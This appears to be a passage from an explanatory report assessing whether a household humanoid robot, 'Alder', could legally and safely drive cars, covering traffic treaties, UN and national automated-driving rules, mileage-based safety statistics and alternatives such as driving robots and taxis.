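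International treaties are less flexible. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and defines a driver as a person. An article in force since July 2022 treats that requirement as satisfied while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with national law on its operation. But the convention defines an automated driving system as a vehicle system, which describes a computer wired to the brakes much better than a robot that also does housework. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, to which the United States is a party, also requires a driver and has no equivalent article, so countries bound only by that treaty have had to rely on interpretation.

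The Vienna Convention requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. A licensed person in the passenger seat who can only give Alder spoken instructions would struggle to meet that requirement. This weakens the argument an owner might make that the passenger is the driver and Alder is only a tool, like the hand controls in an adapted car.

The United Nations' new rules for fully automated driving don't help Alder. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two matching texts, one under a 1958 agreement and one under a 1998 agreement. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, but those in the 1998 agreement, which include the United States, Canada and China, don't have to, according to The Korea Herald's *First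 global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The text under the 1958 agreement was still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations notified countries of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object, after which it will take effect unless more than a fifth do (United Nations, 2026). WAM reported in June that the rules would apply in about a month (*New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), so an assessor may come across the wrong date.

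GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) covers the approval of motor vehicles, such as cars, buses and lorries, with regard to their automated driving systems. Alder isn't a motor vehicle, and its maker could hardly seek approval for a car that another company built and the owner bought ten years ago. Experts who reviewed the other UN vehicle rules concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need categories of their own (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but neither category would obviously cover a robot driving somebody else's car.

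Since 2021, Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The vehicle must have its own autonomous driving function and a permit from the federal motor transport authority. A person must supervise it but need not be inside it. Alder's owner would have none of these approvals.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if the vehicle's own equipment can control it safely and legally. BSI's *Automated driving* (2023) traces the "safely and legally" condition to a 2022 report by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform. A robot that walks in and out of the car would be hard to count as part of the vehicle's equipment. The government has been aiming to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so even a conventional self-driving car would have to wait or take part in an earlier pilot.

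In the United States, federal rules mostly cover vehicles, while the states license drivers and regulate traffic. Carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval first, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The law firm adds that the UN rules won't automatically change US law. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would replace the states' differing rules with a clearer federal framework.

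State definitions of an automated driving system differ. Texas Transportation Code's *Section 545.451. Definitions* (2023) describes one as hardware and software that can do all the driving "when installed on a motor vehicle", including the manoeuvres needed after a failure. Calling Alder "installed" because it is strapped into the seat would strain the word. West Virginia Legislature's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Act* has a similar definition that doesn't use "installed". A lawyer could argue that Alder meets that definition if it can do all the driving, but the definition doesn't give anyone permission to drive. An assessor would need to check the rest of the Act and any later amendments in both states.

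Firlej and Taeihagh's *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) found that the US Department of Transportation's guidance no longer treated human control of vehicles as necessary, while many states still wanted a person to keep control. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reports on how 81 federal vehicle standards apply to new designs, particularly those with automated driving.

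This change is unlikely to help a humanoid, because it also lets companies remove the controls the robot would use. Funk and O'Neil (2026) reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that Amazon's Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 such vehicles over two years. NHTSA has also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals, though that rule was still pending in July.

### How far Alder would have to drive

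Suppose the law did accept a robot driver, and Alder's maker wanted to show by road testing alone that Alder kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, worked out how long that would take for driverless cars. They used the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

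The 3/n bound works the same way with miles in place of trials. For 95% confidence, the distance m that Alder would have to drive without a death is

m = 3/r ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years, and a single Alder would take about 1,250 years.

A safe robot could also fail this test. If Alder killed people at half the human rate, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the maker would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

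Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would support a similar claim about injuries, and a hundred cars could drive that far in about two months. But a robot that causes fewer minor injuries might still cause more deaths, for instance if it drove gently in town but failed to see pedestrians on unlit roads.

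Commercial fleets have made the distance easier for robotaxi companies to cover. Private fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to The Korea Herald. If each vehicle drove 150 miles a day, together they would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But that total would combine several companies' systems, and none of it would be evidence about a humanoid. The vehicles would also be carrying passengers among the public as they accumulated those miles, so the total couldn't justify allowing them on the road in the first place.

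Even large fleets don't always produce a usable crash rate. Funk and O'Neil cite the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as saying that most companies don't report their mileage to the US government. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate crashes per mile. The institute also says there is no clear standard for which incidents companies must report.

### How companies argue that a driverless car is safe

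Makers of driverless cars are now expected to support their claims with virtual, track and road tests, a safety case covering the entire driving task, and monitoring after the vehicles go into use (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The standard is that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

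Under the draft, as Sidley describes it, the manufacturer states the operational design domain, explains how it has controlled the hazards, and shows that its simulations are credible. Auditors check the company's safety management, and authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. The car also has to record safety-related data, which investigators can use after a crash.

The draft sets no numerical pass mark. It contains broad requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and leaves the manufacturer to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. This makes sense for systems that use different sensors in different places, but it relies heavily on the quality of the evidence and its reviewers. Funk and O'Neil reported that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, complained that Zoox had offered promises without data. *First UN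 Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the new rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

The system also has to obey traffic law, which is harder to demonstrate than it sounds. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022) includes work by engineers at the German Aerospace Center who tried to turn part of Germany's traffic rules into a form that software can check. Their main difficulty was making sure the software's version of a rule meant the same as the legal one. An instruction such as "drive carefully" has to become something a program can measure.

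Alder's maker would have to do all this work and would also face a difficulty that a carmaker doesn't, because Alder's maker controls the robot but not the car. The owner might change the tyres, let the brake pads wear down or move the seat back 5 cm, and the carmaker might alter the pedal response in an update. Each new model of car would have a different view and pedals. If Alder's maker supported 20 models, it would have to test each one or show why the evidence from one applied to another.

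The verdict is therefore to refuse driving on public roads. There is no evidence that Alder's sensors and limbs are suitable for driving, its emergency stop doesn't control the car, and in most places no authority could approve the robot and car together even if the tests went well. A supervising adult doesn't change this verdict unless they have a brake and steering wheel within reach, and then they are driving, or very nearly so.

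The maker also has to enforce the refusal before Alder gets into the driver's seat, because once the car is moving, the robot would have to drive to do anything safer than freeze. The simplest way to do this is to leave vehicles off the task list and make Alder refuse to sit behind any steering wheel. The change file should record what would reopen the decision, such as a legal route for approving a separate robot driver, or a supported car with its own tested backup.

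### Robot drivers compared with automated vehicles

One argument for robot drivers is that most households won't have a self-driving car for a long time, since the average car in the United States is more than twelve years old. A robot that could work ordinary controls might drive a household's current car, its next one and a borrowed van. *Self-Body Image Acquisition and Posture Generation with Redundancy* (2024) makes this argument for humanoids and adds that the same robot could carry things when it wasn't driving.

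Kawaharazuka, Tsuzuki and colleagues argue in *Toward Autonomous Driving by Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (2024) that a flexible body with many sensors suits the physical contact involved in sitting in a car, pressing pedals and turning a wheel. Their trial with the humanoid Musashi supports the idea that a humanoid can operate a car's controls, but it is weak evidence that the car can be left unmodified, because the test car carried extra equipment.

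The independent brake is a more serious problem for the argument, because each part that safety requires in the car reduces the robot's advantage. Even the ten-metre move is acceptably safe only if the car has equipment that can brake and cut the power without the robot. After paying for that, an owner who added electronic steering and a few cameras would have much of a conventional automated car, without the robot's problems of foot travel, slipping hands and a low view over the bonnet.

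Fitting automation to an old car is also difficult, because the installer has to connect it to steering and brakes that the carmaker may not have designed for outside control, and somebody has to assess the result. In 2016 the American company Comma cancelled its first add-on driving kit after NHTSA asked for information about its safety. The Corolla trial later used Comma's system, but a person still had to sit ready to brake. For most owners of old cars, a taxi or a friend will remain the better option for some time.

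A robot driver makes more sense on a dangerous site. Suppose a lorry is blocking the only road into a contaminated factory yard. Everyone has left, so there are no pedestrians to hit, but a human driver sent in could be killed. A remotely operated robot could climb in, move the lorry, get out and close a valve. The robot in *NimbRo Rescue* drove a vehicle and then climbed out of it, which a kit fitted to the pedals couldn't do. If many vehicles on the site make the same journey every day, though, fitting each with remote control would probably be safer and more reliable than sending a robot from cab to cab.

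Test-track engineers use driving robots, which are actuators that clamp to the steering wheel and pedals and repeat a manoeuvre precisely without permanently converting the car. These robots can't walk or do household chores, but engineers can choose the attachment for each car and test it on a closed track. For repeated driving without a person inside, a driving robot seems a better starting point than a household humanoid.

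Disabled owners have a strong claim to better transport. Some can't drive even with hand controls, and a robot driver could let them go out without waiting for a relative. But they would also be the passengers least able to take over if the robot's foot slipped, so their need makes good evidence of safety more important. A driverless taxi assessed as a complete vehicle would serve many of them better, if it has room for a wheelchair.

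A robot could still help between the front door and the car without controlling the vehicle, by carrying bags, holding a door or folding a wheelchair into the boot. Alder couldn't load the wheelchair, because its limit is 5 kg and most wheelchairs weigh more. It might manage the bags, but its approval covers only dry, level, lit indoor floors, so the maker would have to write and test a new entry for the garden path.
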